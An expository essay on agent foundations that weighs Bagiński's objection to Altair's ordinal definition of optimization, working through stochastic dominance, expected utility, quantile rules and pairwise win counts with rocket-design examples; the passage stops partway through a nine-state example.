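# Does measuring optimization by value or reward empty the ordinal definition of optimization?

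## What does it mean to define optimization by an ordering?

In agent foundations, a field that tries to define agents and goals mathematically, optimization is the tendency of a system to end up in a small and otherwise unlikely part of its possible states. Examples include a computer program approaching the minimum of a function, natural selection, a farmer fetching an odd piece of metal to repair a tractor, and a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley. Researchers have not settled on a definition, as the research group Dovetail acknowledges on its wiki page *Optimization*.

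One way to define optimization is to rank every state a system could be in from worst to best, without assigning numbers, and to count the system as optimizing when its state moves up the ranking. The core of this idea goes back to Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), and Alex Altair's *Introduction to optimization* (2023) develops it in detail. Mateusz Bagiński objected to it in a May 2024 LessWrong post, *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame*. He argued that once chance is involved, nobody can measure optimization without giving the states real numbers and adding those numbers up over time, which amounts to reward maximization. If he is right, the ranking may be redundant.

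### States, trajectories and the ordering

Altair starts from the mathematical notion of a dynamical system, which consists of a set of states and a rule that takes the system from one state to the next. A state describes the entire system at one moment. The rule is deterministic, so each starting state leads to exactly one sequence of later states, called its trajectory. The amount of detail a state needs depends on the case. For a stone on a slope, the shape of the ground and some Newtonian mechanics are enough, while a rocket may require the arrangement of its atoms.

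Altair treats the criterion as an input supplied by the person doing the measuring. It is a state ordering, a ranking of all the states from worse to better. He writes x ≾ y when state y ranks at least as high as state x. The ordering has to be transitive (if x ≾ y and y ≾ z, then x ≾ z). It also has to cover every pair of states, though ties are allowed, because otherwise one could not tell whether moving from one state to the other counts as optimization. The ordering doesn't have to be an explicit list. In numerical optimization, for example, a loss function computes an error for each candidate solution, and a smaller error means a higher rank.

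Ordinal optimization is the movement of a system's state up such an ordering. (Engineers use the same phrase for something else, a simulation method that picks out good designs by comparing their ranks instead of estimating each one's performance precisely.)

Altair's two running examples take place on a foggy planet. In the first, space probes land all over the surface, then roll a long way and gather in clusters because the ground is full of craters. The implicit ordering ranks states by how low the probes are, with the crater floor at the top. In the second, a robotic mission loads rock samples into a rocket that flies back to Earth. This ordering ranks states with the samples safely on Earth high, and practically everything else ties for last place. A probe reaches the crater floor almost regardless of its internal structure, but the rocket never leaves the ground if its internals are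 slightly wrong. Both systems optimize under this definition because each moves toward states that rank higher in its ordering.

So the definition does not require an agent. Altair avoids the phrase "preference ordering" because it suggests a mind that holds the preference, and a crater has no mind. Bagiński uses the phrase but agrees that no agent is needed. His example is a container of gas whose states are ranked by entropy. As two separate gases mix, the state moves up the ranking, and no part of the container is responsible for this.

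To compare optimizers, one splits the system into an agent and its environment. The agent has a policy, a rule that determines what it does in each situation. Different policies move the same environment to different states, and one can ask which policy moves it highest in the ordering.

Under a definition like this, any system counts as a powerful optimizer if we watch what it does and then rank each later state above the one before. Altair acknowledged this problem in reply to a reader's question on the draft, and he thinks it is important but solved. Yudkowsky had raised a version of it in 2008, when he asked how we know, after a coin lands thirty times in some random-looking pattern, that no mind wanted exactly that pattern. His answer, which borrows from the theory of data compression, is that ascribing a goal to a system is useful only when a message stating the goal, and how powerfully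 the system pursues it, shortens the total description of what we go on to observe. An ordering copied from the coin's own history doesn't shorten the description, because stating the ordering takes as long as listing the flips. This test helps us decide when an ordering is worth using, but the definition applies only relative to an ordering that someone has already chosen.

### Better, with no "how much better"

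Altair warns in a footnote that the state ordering is "emphatically not a utility function". A utility function gives each outcome a number, and the expected value of those numbers ranks lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. Its zero point and unit are arbitrary, like those of a temperature scale, but the relative sizes of the gaps between outcomes are not. An ordering has no such gaps, so scoring three states 0, 1 and 2 gives the same ordering as scoring them 0, 1 and 100. If the scores were utilities, the two sets would justify taking different amounts of risk to reach the best state.

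(Altair makes the point with a milder pair: if a function C fits the ordering, then so does 3C + 5. Those two would also count as the same utility function, so the example shows that the numbers are not unique without showing how much freedom an ordering leaves.)

He leaves the gaps out because he thinks people need utilities for decisions between uncertain prospects, and measuring optimization involves no such decision. When a reader of the draft asked how bad a state could get, he replied that the question has no meaning within an ordering. One can add a measure of badness that agrees with the ordering, but he sees no need for it in analysing this concept of optimization. Bagiński's objection bears on the reason for leaving the gaps out. Bagiński assumes that a measure of optimization should show which of two agents optimizes more, and when chance affects what the agents bring about, that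 looks like a comparison of uncertain prospects.

Second, a state's rank does not depend on what the state will lead to. By the criterion "samples safely on Earth", samples sitting in a fuelled rocket on the foreign planet are no more optimized than samples scattered by an explosion after launch, even though most people would much rather have the fuelled rocket. Altair points out that one must know which later states count as good before one can say how promising a state is, and the ordering records only which states are good. In his companion draft, *The optimization toolbox* (2023), he accepts that an agent that invests, say by spending years learning before it acts, can move down the ordering for a long time before it rises quickly past a rival that improved steadily, and that the early decline still counts as a decline. He suggests that a curve of this shape may be a sign that an agent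 is present, since agents can accept worse states now for the sake of better ones later.

### From ranks to bits

An ordering alone shows only whether a state has risen. To quantify how far, Yudkowsky also needs a measure on the space of outcomes, which for a finite set can be a simple count. He counts the outcomes that rank at least as high as the one the process achieved, then divides by the total. The result is the probability that a random draw would do at least as well. Because these probabilities get extremely small, he takes the base-2 logarithm of the reciprocal, which gives a score in bits. LessWrong's overview page, *Optimization*, gives the example of an outcome that only one random try in a million would match, which scores about 19.9 bits.

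The number describes how small a target the process hit and contains no information about the search. Commenters complained in 2008 that the formula ignores how many trials a process needed. One of them argued that finding the highest point seems to take more skill in a landscape with many hills than in one with a single hill, though a random draw has the same chance of finding it in both. Yudkowsky replied that this was a question about effort, and that he was only integrating over a measure.

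In the same post, he wrote that a preference ordering is enough for a final outcome, but that an action or plan with probabilistic consequences requires a utility function. The degree of optimization is then the improbability of finding a plan with such high expected utility among all possible plans. The ordinal measure was therefore limited from the start to outcomes that have already happened, which matters for the later dispute.

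Altair keeps Yudkowsky's idea and replaces the count with a probability distribution p, which one may call the reference distribution. It describes what someone would expect of the system without the optimization in question, and he leaves its choice to whoever does the measuring. The tail mass of a state x is the reference probability of all states at least as good as x:

T(x) = the sum of p(y) over every state y with x ≾ y

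The state's absolute optimization is the number of bits that correspond to this probability:

Ω(x) = log₂(1 / T(x)) = −log₂ T(x)

Each additional bit halves the tail mass. The worst state has a tail mass of 1, because every state is at least as good as it, so it scores 0 bits. Altair works through a system with eight equally likely states and no ties, which gives the following values.

| State | Tail mass | Absolute optimization (bits) | Gain over the state below (bits) |
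|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 8/8 | 0 | – |
| 7th best | 7/8 | 0.193 | 0.193 |
| 6th best | 6/8 | 0.415 | 0.222 |
| 5th best | 5/8 | 0.678 | 0.263 |
| 4th best | 4/8 | 1 | 0.322 |
| 3rd best | 3/8 | 1.415 | 0.415 |
| 2nd best | 2/8 | 2 | 0.585 |
| Best | 1/8 | 3 | 1 |

The ordering only ranks each state one place above the state below it. In bits, as the last column shows, the final step is about five times as large as the first. These distances come from the reference distribution and the logarithm, so a different distribution over the same eight states in the same order would give different distances.

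Ties also change the scores. Suppose the eight states are the possible results of three coin flips and the criterion is the number of heads. Each result still has a probability of 1/8, but there are now only four ranks. Three heads still score 3 bits. Two heads score 1 bit, because half of all results contain at least two heads, and one head scores only 0.193 bits. With N flips, N heads score N bits, and k heads score fewer than k bits whenever 0 < k < N.

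Absolute optimization belongs to a single state, whereas the definition was about movement. So Altair takes the difference between two states. The relative optimization of a system that goes from x to y is

Ω(y | x) = Ω(y) − Ω(x) = log₂(T(x) / T(y))

Moving from the fourth-best of the eight states to the best gives 3 − 1 = 2 bits, and moving back gives −2. Staying in the same state or moving between tied states gives 0. These results hold when the same reference distribution applies at both moments, but the framework also lets the distribution change over time, in which case they may not hold.

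Altair expects the relative quantity to matter more in practice, and he says he is uneasy about where the absolute scale puts its zero. It seems to him that an average state should score zero and the worst state should score negative. He compares this to voltage, which is only meaningful between two points, although engineers assign a zero for convenience.

*The optimization toolbox* adds two more quantities. The first, counterfactual optimization, accounts for the fact that some systems drift up an ordering by default. It is the relative optimization along one trajectory minus the average over a set of starting states for the same span of time. The second is optimization power, which Altair proposes to define as the number of bits per unit of time, by analogy with power in physics. Since 2008, people had often used the term for what he calls absolute optimization.

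With the ordering alone, one can say that a trajectory rises and for how long. Dovetail's wiki page *Order-theoretic optimization* defends starting from so little on the grounds that a theorem with fewer premises applies to more of the world, and a definition with fewer parts makes it easier to see what is true. The page adds that saying one trajectory optimizes more strongly than another would typically require a probability measure, "or even a utility function". Altair, who measures optimization in bits, uses a probability measure. Bagiński asks what else is needed when the outcomes themselves are uncertain.

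### Reward, return and two meanings of "value function"

His conclusion uses the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from numerical feedback. At each time step the agent receives a number, the reward. The return is the sum of the rewards from a given moment on. Later rewards often count for less because a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 multiplies each reward once for every step of delay, making the return r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … With a reward of 1 at each of three steps and γ = 0.9, the return is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. With the same reward forever, it is 10. One use of discounting is therefore to keep an endless sum of bounded rewards finite. The alternative is to set a horizon, a last step after which rewards no longer count. In both cases, the standard aim is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

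In reinforcement learning, a "value function" gives the expected return from a state when the agent follows a particular policy. Bagiński's value function instead assigns a real number directly to each state to represent how good that state is. He chose the word "value" because "utility" and "reward" would have brought in assumptions from decision theory and reinforcement learning that he did not want to make. A plainer name for this number is "state value". In the rocket example, if only samples on Earth matter, the fuelled rocket on its launch pad and the wreck after an explosion have the same low state value. But the fuelled rocket has a high reinforcement-learning value if the policy is to launch it and the launch is likely to succeed, because it will probably lead to a good state. State values therefore follow Altair's rule that a state's standing ignores its future, while value functions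 in reinforcement learning are designed to take that future into account.

### The argument of 2024

Bagiński's case against the ordinal definition runs in five steps.

1. A state ordering settles which of two states is better and nothing more. In a deterministic world this can be enough to compare two agents. Let each one act on the same environment, fix a time at which to look, and see whose state ranks higher.
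2. When chance plays a part, an agent brings about a lottery over states. An ordering of states does not in general rank lotteries, so a comparison of agents needs state values.
3. Absolute optimization can provide them. A reference distribution, for instance the probabilities that some default agent would produce, turns each rank into a number of bits, and one can average bits over a lottery.
4. A system passes through many states on its way. To score a whole run, someone has to choose a horizon or a discount factor and add up the expected values of the states at each step.
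5. Picking the agent with the highest expected sum is reward maximisation, with bits as the reward. Nearly every environment of interest is uncertain given what we can know about it, so measuring optimization in practice means using real numbers, and the ordinal concept loses much of its apparent usefulness.

He concludes only that the argument "casts some doubt" on the concept, and he admits that it may be just his intuition that there must be meaningful distances between neighbouring states. He also credits Altair with a possible solution, which is that there may be conditions under which an ordering of states is enough to order whole trajectories, at least approximately, without any real numbers.

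## Why can an ordering of states not rank two agents when chance is involved?

In *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame*, Bagiński uses a small example to argue that comparing agents under chance requires numerical values for states. An environment can end up in any of four states, with s1 the best and s4 the worst. Agent 1 brings about s1 or s3, each with probability 0.5. Agent 2 brings about s2 with probability 0.99 and s4 with probability 0.01.

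In *Introduction to optimization*, Altair mentions that the end states of his rocket example could be ranked more finely, by how many of the samples reach Earth. Let s1 be the state in which all of them do, s2 most, s3 a few, and s4 none. Suppose an engineer has to choose between two rocket designs. The first has an even chance of returning all the samples or only a few. The second returns most of them 99 times in 100 and none otherwise.

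In Bagiński's general set-up, the rule that moves the system forward takes a probability distribution over states and returns another one, so even an exactly known starting state can lead to a spread of later states. He allows that some agents may steer so reliably that the result is practically certain, and one can then compare them as in a deterministic world. The two agents in the example do not steer that reliably.

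### When the ordering is enough

An ordering can still rank some agents when chance is involved. Suppose agent 3 reaches s1 or s2 with probability 0.5 each. It has the same chance of reaching s1 as agent 1, but otherwise it reaches s2, while agent 1 reaches s3. Agent 3 is therefore better than agent 1, however large the differences in value between the states are.

The general criterion is first-order stochastic dominance. One lottery dominates another if it offers at least as high a chance of a state that good or better at every rank, and a higher chance at some rank. To check this, one adds up each lottery's probabilities from the top of the ordering and compares the totals at each rank.

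| Chance of reaching | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| s2 or better | 0.5 | 0.99 | 1 |
| s3 or better | 1 | 0.99 | 1 |
| s4 or better | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Agent 3 dominates agents 1 and 2, but neither of those dominates the other. Agent 1 is more likely to reach s1 (0.5 against 0), while agent 2 is more likely to reach s2 or better (0.99 against 0.5). Agent 1 is also slightly more likely to reach s3 or better, because it never ends in the worst state.

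Why does dominance settle the matter without any values? Write u(s) for the value of a state s. A lottery's expected value is then the value of the worst state, plus the size of each step up the ranking multiplied by the chance of getting at least that far:

expected value = u(s4) + P(s3 or better) · [u(s3) − u(s4)] + P(s2 or better) · [u(s2) − u(s3)] + P(s1) · [u(s1) − u(s2)]

If the values respect the ordering, every step is positive. A lottery that is ahead in some rows of the table and behind in none therefore has the higher total, whatever the sizes of the steps. If each lottery is ahead in some row, we can give either one the higher total by making the step large enough in a row where it is ahead. So all value assignments that fit the ordering agree on which of two lotteries is better exactly when one dominates the other.

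### One ordering, two verdicts

For agents 1 and 2 the sizes matter. Since the zero point and the unit are arbitrary, one can set u(s1) = 1 and u(s4) = 0. The expected values are then

agent 1: 0.5 · 1 + 0.5 · u(s3) = 0.5 + 0.5u(s3)

agent 2: 0.99 · u(s2) + 0.01 · 0 = 0.99u(s2)

so agent 1 comes out ahead exactly when 0.5 + 0.5u(s3) > 0.99u(s2). The ordering requires only that u(s2) and u(s3) lie between 0 and 1, with u(s2) the larger.

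Let u(s2) = 0.5 and u(s3) = 0.1. Agent 1 scores 0.55 and agent 2 scores 0.495. If u(s2) alone rises to 0.9, agent 1 still scores 0.55 but agent 2 scores 0.891. The ranking of the agents reverses, even though both sets of values rank the four states identically. An engineer with the first set thinks that getting most of the samples home is only half as good as getting all of them, so she gambles on the full load. An engineer with the second set thinks that most of the samples are nearly as good as all of them, so she takes the safe design.

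An ordering gives no reason to space the ranks equally, as numbering them 3, 2, 1 and 0 does. If we average those numbers, agent 1 scores 2 and agent 2 scores 1.98, but changing the value of s2 from 2 to 2.05 would reverse the result. Bagiński calls this kind of numbering "an unjustified hack" in another part of his post, where he wants to average over time.

The same problem arises with other probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes two even-chance lotteries, one over outcomes numbered 2 and 4 and the other over outcomes numbered 0 and 5. Their averages are 3 and 2.5. If the numbers only record an order, we can replace the 5 with a 10, which raises the second lottery's average to 5. The second lottery now has the higher average, even though the order of the outcomes hasn't changed.

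### Where decision theory gets its numbers

Decision theorists have a standard way of justifying numbers whose differences count. It comes from a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. The theorem starts from an ordering too, but this one ranks lotteries, including lotteries whose prizes are further lotteries. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out, the ranking has to satisfy four axioms. Completeness and transitivity are the conditions that Altair places on a state ordering, applied here to lotteries. Continuity and independence concern mixtures of lotteries:

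- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, this remains true after one mixes each of them with the same third lottery C, in the same proportion.

A ranking satisfies all four axioms if and only if it orders lotteries by the expected value of some utility function u on the outcomes. Choosing a zero point and a unit makes u unique.

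In the example, we get the numbers by asking the engineer what chance of s1, with s4 as the alternative, she would find exactly as good as getting s2 for certain. If she answers 0.9, we set u(s2) = 0.9. If she answers 0.1 to the same question about s3, we set u(s3) = 0.1. Continuity guarantees that such answers exist. So far, each number only records how getting one state for certain compares with one gamble, so we can't yet use it to rank other lotteries.

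The independence axiom allows one to replace s2, wherever it appears as a prize, with the equivalent gamble without making the lottery better or worse. Agent 2's lottery then becomes a 0.99 chance of a gamble that yields s1 with probability 0.9, so its overall chance of s1 is 0.891. Agent 1 reaches s1 directly half the time and otherwise has a gamble that yields s1 with probability 0.1, so its overall chance is 0.55. Each lottery now contains only the best and the worst state, so the one with the higher chance of the best state ranks higher. These chances are the expected values from before. Without independence, one could not make this substitution, and u(s2) would not carry the same weight in every lottery.

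Many people's choices violate this axiom. In a problem that the economist Maurice Allais introduced in the early 1950s, people first choose between $2,400 for certain and a lottery with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. They then choose between a 34% chance of $2,400 and a 33% chance of $2,500, with nothing otherwise. Many take the certain $2,400 in the first choice and the 33% chance of $2,500 in the second. If the utility of nothing is 0, the first choice requires 0.34u($2,400) to exceed 0.33u($2,500), and the second requires the reverse, so no utilities fit both choices.

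Some decision theorists conclude that these people are making a mistake, and others that the axiom is too strong. The LessWrong essay *The Entangled Dimensions of Decision Theory* discusses an earlier argument that the independence axiom demands more than rational choice requires, and that rejecting it does not by itself make a person inconsistent.

The theorem therefore derives its numbers from an ordering of lotteries, which contains information that an ordering of states lacks. Anyone who has the whole ordering of lotteries has already ranked agent 1 against agent 2. If the engineer accepts the axioms, she doesn't have to consider each pair of lotteries separately, because her two answers about s2 and s3 fix her ranking of every lottery over the four states.

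### Does an open question call for real values?

The two assignments of values prove that the ordering does not determine which of these two agents ranks higher, but not that only real values can determine it. Bagiński makes both claims in consecutive sentences and gives no separate argument for the second.

He asks about the "expected optimization" each agent achieves, and an expectation is an average, which needs numbers. This wording slightly obscures a step in the argument, because one can compare two lotteries without averaging. A person with Allais's preferences ranks lotteries that stochastic dominance leaves open, and no averaging of fixed values can reproduce that ranking. Other rules use only ranks and probabilities, such as comparing the agents' median results or asking which agent more often gets the higher-ranked result. These may or may not be good ways to measure optimization,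 but their existence means that the need for real values requires an argument.

Bagiński chose the word "value" to avoid assumptions that include the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. This makes his objection more general in one respect, since it applies to any measure of optimization and not only to the preferences of rational agents. But without the axioms, he can't use the best-known argument that a sensible ranking of lotteries has to come from values on states.

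Dovetail's wiki page *Values* makes the point more cautiously. In its example, an agent can go left, which keeps the world as it is, or right, which leads to either a good or a bad outcome. To decide, the agent must judge whether the chance of the good outcome is worth the risk of the bad one. According to the page, the usual way is to assign probabilities and utilities and compute an expected value for each action. The page is right to call this only the usual way, because the example shows that the agent needs more than an ordering of the three outcomes but leaves open what else it needs.

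One could also leave agents 1 and 2 unranked. Altair's reason for requiring a state ordering to cover every pair of states does not obviously apply to lotteries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that many hold that even a rational agent's preferences need not be complete. A measure that ranked agent 3 above the other two but did not rank agents 1 and 2 against each other would still be informative, though it would not help someone who has to choose between those two.

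### Altair's reply: utilities are for agents

Altair wrote his drafts a year before the objection, but an answer can be built from them. In comments on the introduction, he takes "a clear stand on separating optimization and agency". He treats optimization as the broader notion, which probably covers even solar flares. Agents are a special kind of optimizer that form beliefs about their environment, model the effects of their own actions, and choose among those actions. He wants to understand optimizers in general before the more complicated case of agents.

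On this view, utilities belong to agents because agents have to choose between lotteries. Natural selection doesn't choose between a safe mutation and a risky one, since mutations just occur and some of their carriers die. The state can still move up an ordering, and we can see this without assuming any attitude to risk.

The strongest version of the reply is that the two-agent example should compare the states the agents reach rather than the gambles they take. No system is ever in the state "s1 or s3 with equal probability". After agent 1 has acted, the environment is in either s1 or s3, and the ordering is enough to compare every possible pair of results. If agent 1 has reached s1, it has done better than agent 2, whichever state agent 2 reached. If agent 1 has reached s3, it has done worse than agent 2 if agent 2 reached s2, and better if agent 2 reached s4.

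The example of the two engineers strengthens the reply. They agree about all four states and all the probabilities, and differ only in how much they would risk for a full load. If the degree of optimization depended on utilities, they would have to disagree about which rocket optimizes more, even though they agree on everything about each rocket and its flight. It seems more natural to say that the difference lies in the engineers.

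Yudkowsky's distinction between final outcomes and plans, in *Measuring Optimization Power*, is much the same. The main question is then whether comparing two optimizers is more like comparing outcomes or comparing plans.

### Choosing before the outcome is known

The engineer has to choose before the launch, when there is no final state to look up in the ordering. Altair's reply does not help her, because by his own account she faces two lotteries and needs utilities to choose between them. He can add that this is a fact about her decision and that her utilities need not enter the definition of optimization. That works as a defence of the definition, but she wanted to know which design is the stronger optimizer, and he can only refer her to her own attitude to risk.

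Waiting to see how the rockets perform wouldn't let her rank the designs. Suppose she launches one rocket of each design, and the risky one does better, bringing everything home while the safe one brings most of it. A month later she repeats the test, and the risky rocket returns with only a few samples. The ordering ranks the flights within each test, but not the designs. To learn about the designs, she would have to fly each of them many times, and the frequencies of the outcomes would converge on the two lotteries she started with. Yudkowsky anticipates this in his remarks on plans, which cover both knowing the probabilities in advance and measuring the consequences repeatedly.

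The difficulty therefore arises whenever we assess an optimizer rather than one of its results, not only in decisions about the future. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post pointed out that games range from fair roulette, which intelligence cannot influence, through blackjack, which it can influence slightly, to chess and Go. A big win at roulette ranks high in the player's ordering and is worth many bits, but it is no evidence that the player is skilled.

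Making the framework deterministic, as Altair does, doesn't help much either. A deterministic rule still yields a lottery when the observer doesn't know the exact starting state, and for something like a rocket the observer never does. Altair faces this problem in *The optimization toolbox* when he tries to measure how robust an optimizing system is. He first considers how the result responds to small changes in a single starting state, but decides that this misses the point, because people care about robustness when they are uncertain, and in most respects they have no idea what the starting state is. He proposes looking at the whole distribution of resulting optimization and taking its expected value, along with other summary statistics.

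He is describing one system there, not ranking two, and he averages bits, which come from a reference distribution rather than from anyone's utilities. He can therefore still claim that measuring optimization requires no utility function. But the average depends on the distances between ranks, so if the engineer used it to compare her two designs, those distances would determine which one scored higher.

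## Can chance be handled with the ordering alone?

Bagiński's claim that real values are necessary fails if some acceptable rule doesn't need them. Economists and statisticians have closely studied two candidates: comparing agents at a fixed quantile, such as the median, and checking which agent does better more often.

### Comparing agents at a fixed quantile

Suppose the engineer flies each rocket design many times and sorts each design's flights from worst to best. She picks a fraction τ, finds the flight that lies this far up each list, and compares the states that the two flights reached. We can call τ the level. A level of 0.5 gives the median, and a level near 0 gives one of the worst flights. In terms of probabilities, the lower τ-quantile of a lottery is the lowest-ranked state s that satisfies

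P(s or worse) ≥ τ

For the agents of the earlier example, including agent 3, which dominates the other two, this gives the following states.

| Level | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Higher of agents 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| above 0, up to 0.01 | s3 | s4 | s2 | agent 1 |
| above 0.01, up to 0.5 | s3 | s2 | s2 | agent 2 |
| above 0.5 | s1 | s2 | s1 | agent 1 |

Agent 1 ranks higher at the lowest levels because it never loses all the samples, and at levels above 0.5 because it often returns all of them. Agent 2 ranks higher in between. The ordering gives no reason to prefer one level over another, so whoever measures has to choose one.

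Choosing the median doesn't quite settle the matter either. Exactly half of agent 1's flights end in s3 and half in s1, so either state could count as its median. The formula above gives s3, which puts agent 2 ahead. The upper quantile, defined as the highest-ranked state s for which P(s or better) ≥ 1 − τ, gives s1 at τ = 0.5, which puts agent 1 ahead. Gilbert and Weng (2016) point out in *Quantile Reinforcement Learning* that the two definitions can disagree whenever the states are discrete. They also mention that companies already make decisions by quantiles, and that Amazon reports optimizing the 99.9% quantile for its cloud services.

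Rostek (2010), in *Quantile Maximization in Decision Theory*, interprets the level as an attitude to downside risk. A person at level 0 judges every option by its worst possible result, and a person at level 1 by its best. Critics object that a person at level 0 would never drive or invest. The level therefore partly takes the place of the two engineers' utilities, but it adds much less to the ordering. A quantile rule needs one number however many states there are, whereas a utility function, once we fix its zero point and unit, needs two for four states and 998 for a thousand.

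### Why quantiles?

If we renumber the states without changing their order, a quantile remains the same state and only its number changes. An average lacks this property. Chambers (2009), in *An axiomatization of quantiles on the domain of distribution functions*, proved that quantiles are the only rules that have it and also meet two milder conditions. He considers rules T that turn each probability distribution over the real numbers into a single number. The conditions are:

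- Ordinal covariance: if φ is a continuous, strictly increasing function that maps the real line onto itself, then applying φ to every outcome changes the result from T to φ(T).
- Monotonicity: if one distribution stochastically dominates another, its result is at least as high.
- Upper semicontinuity: if a sequence of distributions converges to F, then T(F) is at least as high as any number that their results keep approaching.

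*An axiomatization of Λ-quantiles* (Bellini and Peri, 2021) gives a version for distributions on a bounded range, in which a rule that meets all three conditions is the upper quantile at some fixed level. With lower instead of upper semicontinuity, the rule is a lower quantile.

The proof begins with lotteries that have only two possible outcomes. Suppose a rule gave 4 for an even chance of 0 or 10. Some φ leaves 0 and 10 where they are and moves 4 to 7. The lottery is unchanged, so the rule must still give 4, but ordinal covariance requires 7. The rule can avoid this contradiction only by giving 0 or 10. The same reasoning applies to any lottery with finitely many outcomes, so a rule of this kind always returns one of the lottery's possible outcomes.

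As the probability of the better outcome rises from 0 to 1, monotonicity implies that the result switches from the worse outcome to the better one at some probability and never switches back. For any other pair of numbers in the same order, some φ maps 0 and 10 to that pair, so the switch happens at the same probability for every pair, namely 1 minus the level. Semicontinuity determines only the result at exactly that probability.

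The same condition, ordinal covariance, had already appeared in welfare economics. *Ordinal aggregation and quantiles* (Chambers, 2007) combines people's utilities into one utility for society, and ordinal covariance there means that society's utility has the same units as its members' utilities. A quantile rule sets society's utility equal to that of the person at a fixed position in the ranking, for example the worst off.

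Fadina, Liu and Wang (2022), in *One axiom to rule them all*, need only one condition. They also allow φ to have flat stretches, so it can merge neighbouring ranks but never reverse them. Quantiles are the only rules for which applying any continuous φ of this kind to the outcomes applies the same φ to the result. Monotonicity follows from this condition, so it doesn't have to be assumed separately.

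The word "continuous" matters because no rule can follow every order-preserving φ. Suppose a rule gives r for a lottery spread evenly over the numbers from 0 to 1. One φ sends r and everything above it to 1, and everything below r to 0. Another does the same, except that it sends r itself to 0. The lottery has no chance of landing exactly on r, so both produce the same new lottery over 0 and 1. But the rule would have to give 1 for that lottery to follow the first φ, and 0 to follow the second. This problem doesn't arise with finitely many states, because a continuous rising curve can always be drawn through finitely many rising points.

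Bagiński needs a ranking of agents more than he needs a number for each of them, and Fadina and colleagues prove a version for rankings too. It applies to any complete and transitive ranking of lotteries that depends only on the probabilities and treats every lottery as exactly as good as some certain outcome. Suppose that whenever the ranking places X no higher than Y, it also places φ(X) no higher than φ(Y), for every continuous φ that never reverses the order. Then it compares lotteries by a single fixed quantile. (The theorem also allows the same ranking turned upside down, and a ranking on which everything ties.)

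Rostek reaches quantiles from a person's choices between uncertain options, without assuming probabilities in advance. She has five axioms:

- Ordering: the person's ranking of the options is complete and transitive.
- Pivotal monotonicity: every option has a pivotal event, on which it yields a single outcome. Replacing the outcomes elsewhere makes no difference, as long as those above the pivotal outcome don't fall below it and those below it don't rise above it. Improving the pivotal outcome itself improves the option.
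- Comparative probability: suppose a person would rather receive a prize if one event happens than if another does. Changing what she gets when neither happens must not strictly reverse this preference.
- Non-degeneracy: she isn't indifferent between all options.
- Event continuity: she can divide the possible circumstances into finitely many events so unlikely that adding any one of them to an event doesn't overturn a strict comparison. Except at the extreme levels, this requires infinitely many possible circumstances.

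Apart from a technical condition that any finite set of outcomes meets, these axioms hold exactly when the person ranks options by a quantile. Her choices determine the quantile's level and, if that level is strictly between 0 and 1, her probabilities. They also determine how her utility function orders outcomes, but nothing more about it. Like von Neumann and Morgenstern, Rostek obtains a full theory of choice under uncertainty, but in hers the distances between outcomes never matter.

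### When the list of states is fixed

Chambers's theorem concerns the whole real line, where another number always lies between any two, but the engineer has only four states. Mapping four ranked states onto themselves without changing their order leaves each where it is, so ordinal covariance excludes nothing on this list. She could adopt a rule that assigns 1, 0.9, 0.1 and 0 to the states "all", "most", "a few" and "none of the samples", then averages those values. The rule refers to the states by name, so it doesn't depend on how anyone else numbers them.

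Marichal and Mesiar (2009), in *Meaningful aggregation functions mapping ordinal scales into an ordinal scale*, consider rules that combine two ratings into one rating on the same scale. Only four such rules work on every scale without fixed endpoints: taking the first rating, the second, the lower or the higher. If a rule only has to work on one given scale with k grades, there are k^(k²) possibilities, which is 4¹⁶, or about 4.3 billion, for four grades.

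Bellini and Peri describe a family of rules that makes limited use of this freedom by letting the level depend on the state, provided that it never rises as the states get better. Suppose the level is 0.6 for s4 and s3 but 0.3 for s2 and s1. The rule gives the worst state whose probability of "this or worse" reaches its own level. For agent 1 that probability is 0.5 at both s3, where it falls short of 0.6, and s2, where it exceeds 0.3. So the rule gives s2, a state that agent 1 never reaches. Here s2 serves as a benchmark. Someone measuring rockets may have good reasons to want one, but it doesn't come from the ordering.

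The argument for quantiles therefore depends on wanting one rule that works for every list of states. One reason to want such a rule is that the amount of detail in a list is often arbitrary. Rostek's axioms are restrictive even on a finite list, because she replaces outcomes with others on the same list. Given the ordering and non-degeneracy axioms, pivotal monotonicity amounts to requiring that a person's ranking of two options never reverses when outcomes are replaced in a way that respects the order, even if the replacement merges ranks.

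This requirement rules out any complete ranking that always places a dominating lottery strictly higher, as agents 1 and 2 show. Suppose the mission log merges "all" with "most", and "a few" with "none". Agent 2 then has a 99% chance of the better result and agent 1 has a 50% chance, so agent 2 dominates. Suppose the log instead merges only "most" and "a few" into "some". Agent 1 then gets "all" or "some" with equal probability, while agent 2 gets "some" 99% of the time and otherwise "none", so agent 1 dominates. A ranking that places agent 1 at least as high as agent 2 on the full list must still do so after the first merger, even though agent 2 then dominates. A ranking that places agent 2 at least as high must still do so after the second merger, even though agent 1 then dominates.

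Quantile rules can tie two agents even when one strictly dominates the other. At level 0.25, for example, agents 2 and 3 both get s2, although agent 3 dominates. Comparing a second quantile can break such ties. At level 0.75, for instance, agent 3 gets s1 and agent 2 gets s2. But this adds another level to choose, and merging can then reverse the ranking. With these two levels, agent 2 ranks above agent 1 on the full list but below it once "most" and "a few" are merged into "some".

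### Counting wins

A head-to-head comparison needs no level. The engineer flies one rocket of each design, independently, and sees which does better. Agent 1 wins if it reaches s1 (probability 0.5) or if it reaches s3 while agent 2 loses everything (probability 0.5 · 0.01 = 0.005). Its total probability of winning is 0.505, so it ranks higher. If agent 2 never failed, the two would be tied.

This rule always places a dominating lottery strictly higher. It can, however, run in a circle. Suppose an environment has nine states, numbered from 1 for the worst to 9 for the best, and each of three agents reaches one of three states with equal probability:

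- agent A reaches 2, 4 or 9;
- agent B reaches 1, 6 or 8;
- agent C reaches 3, 5 or 7.

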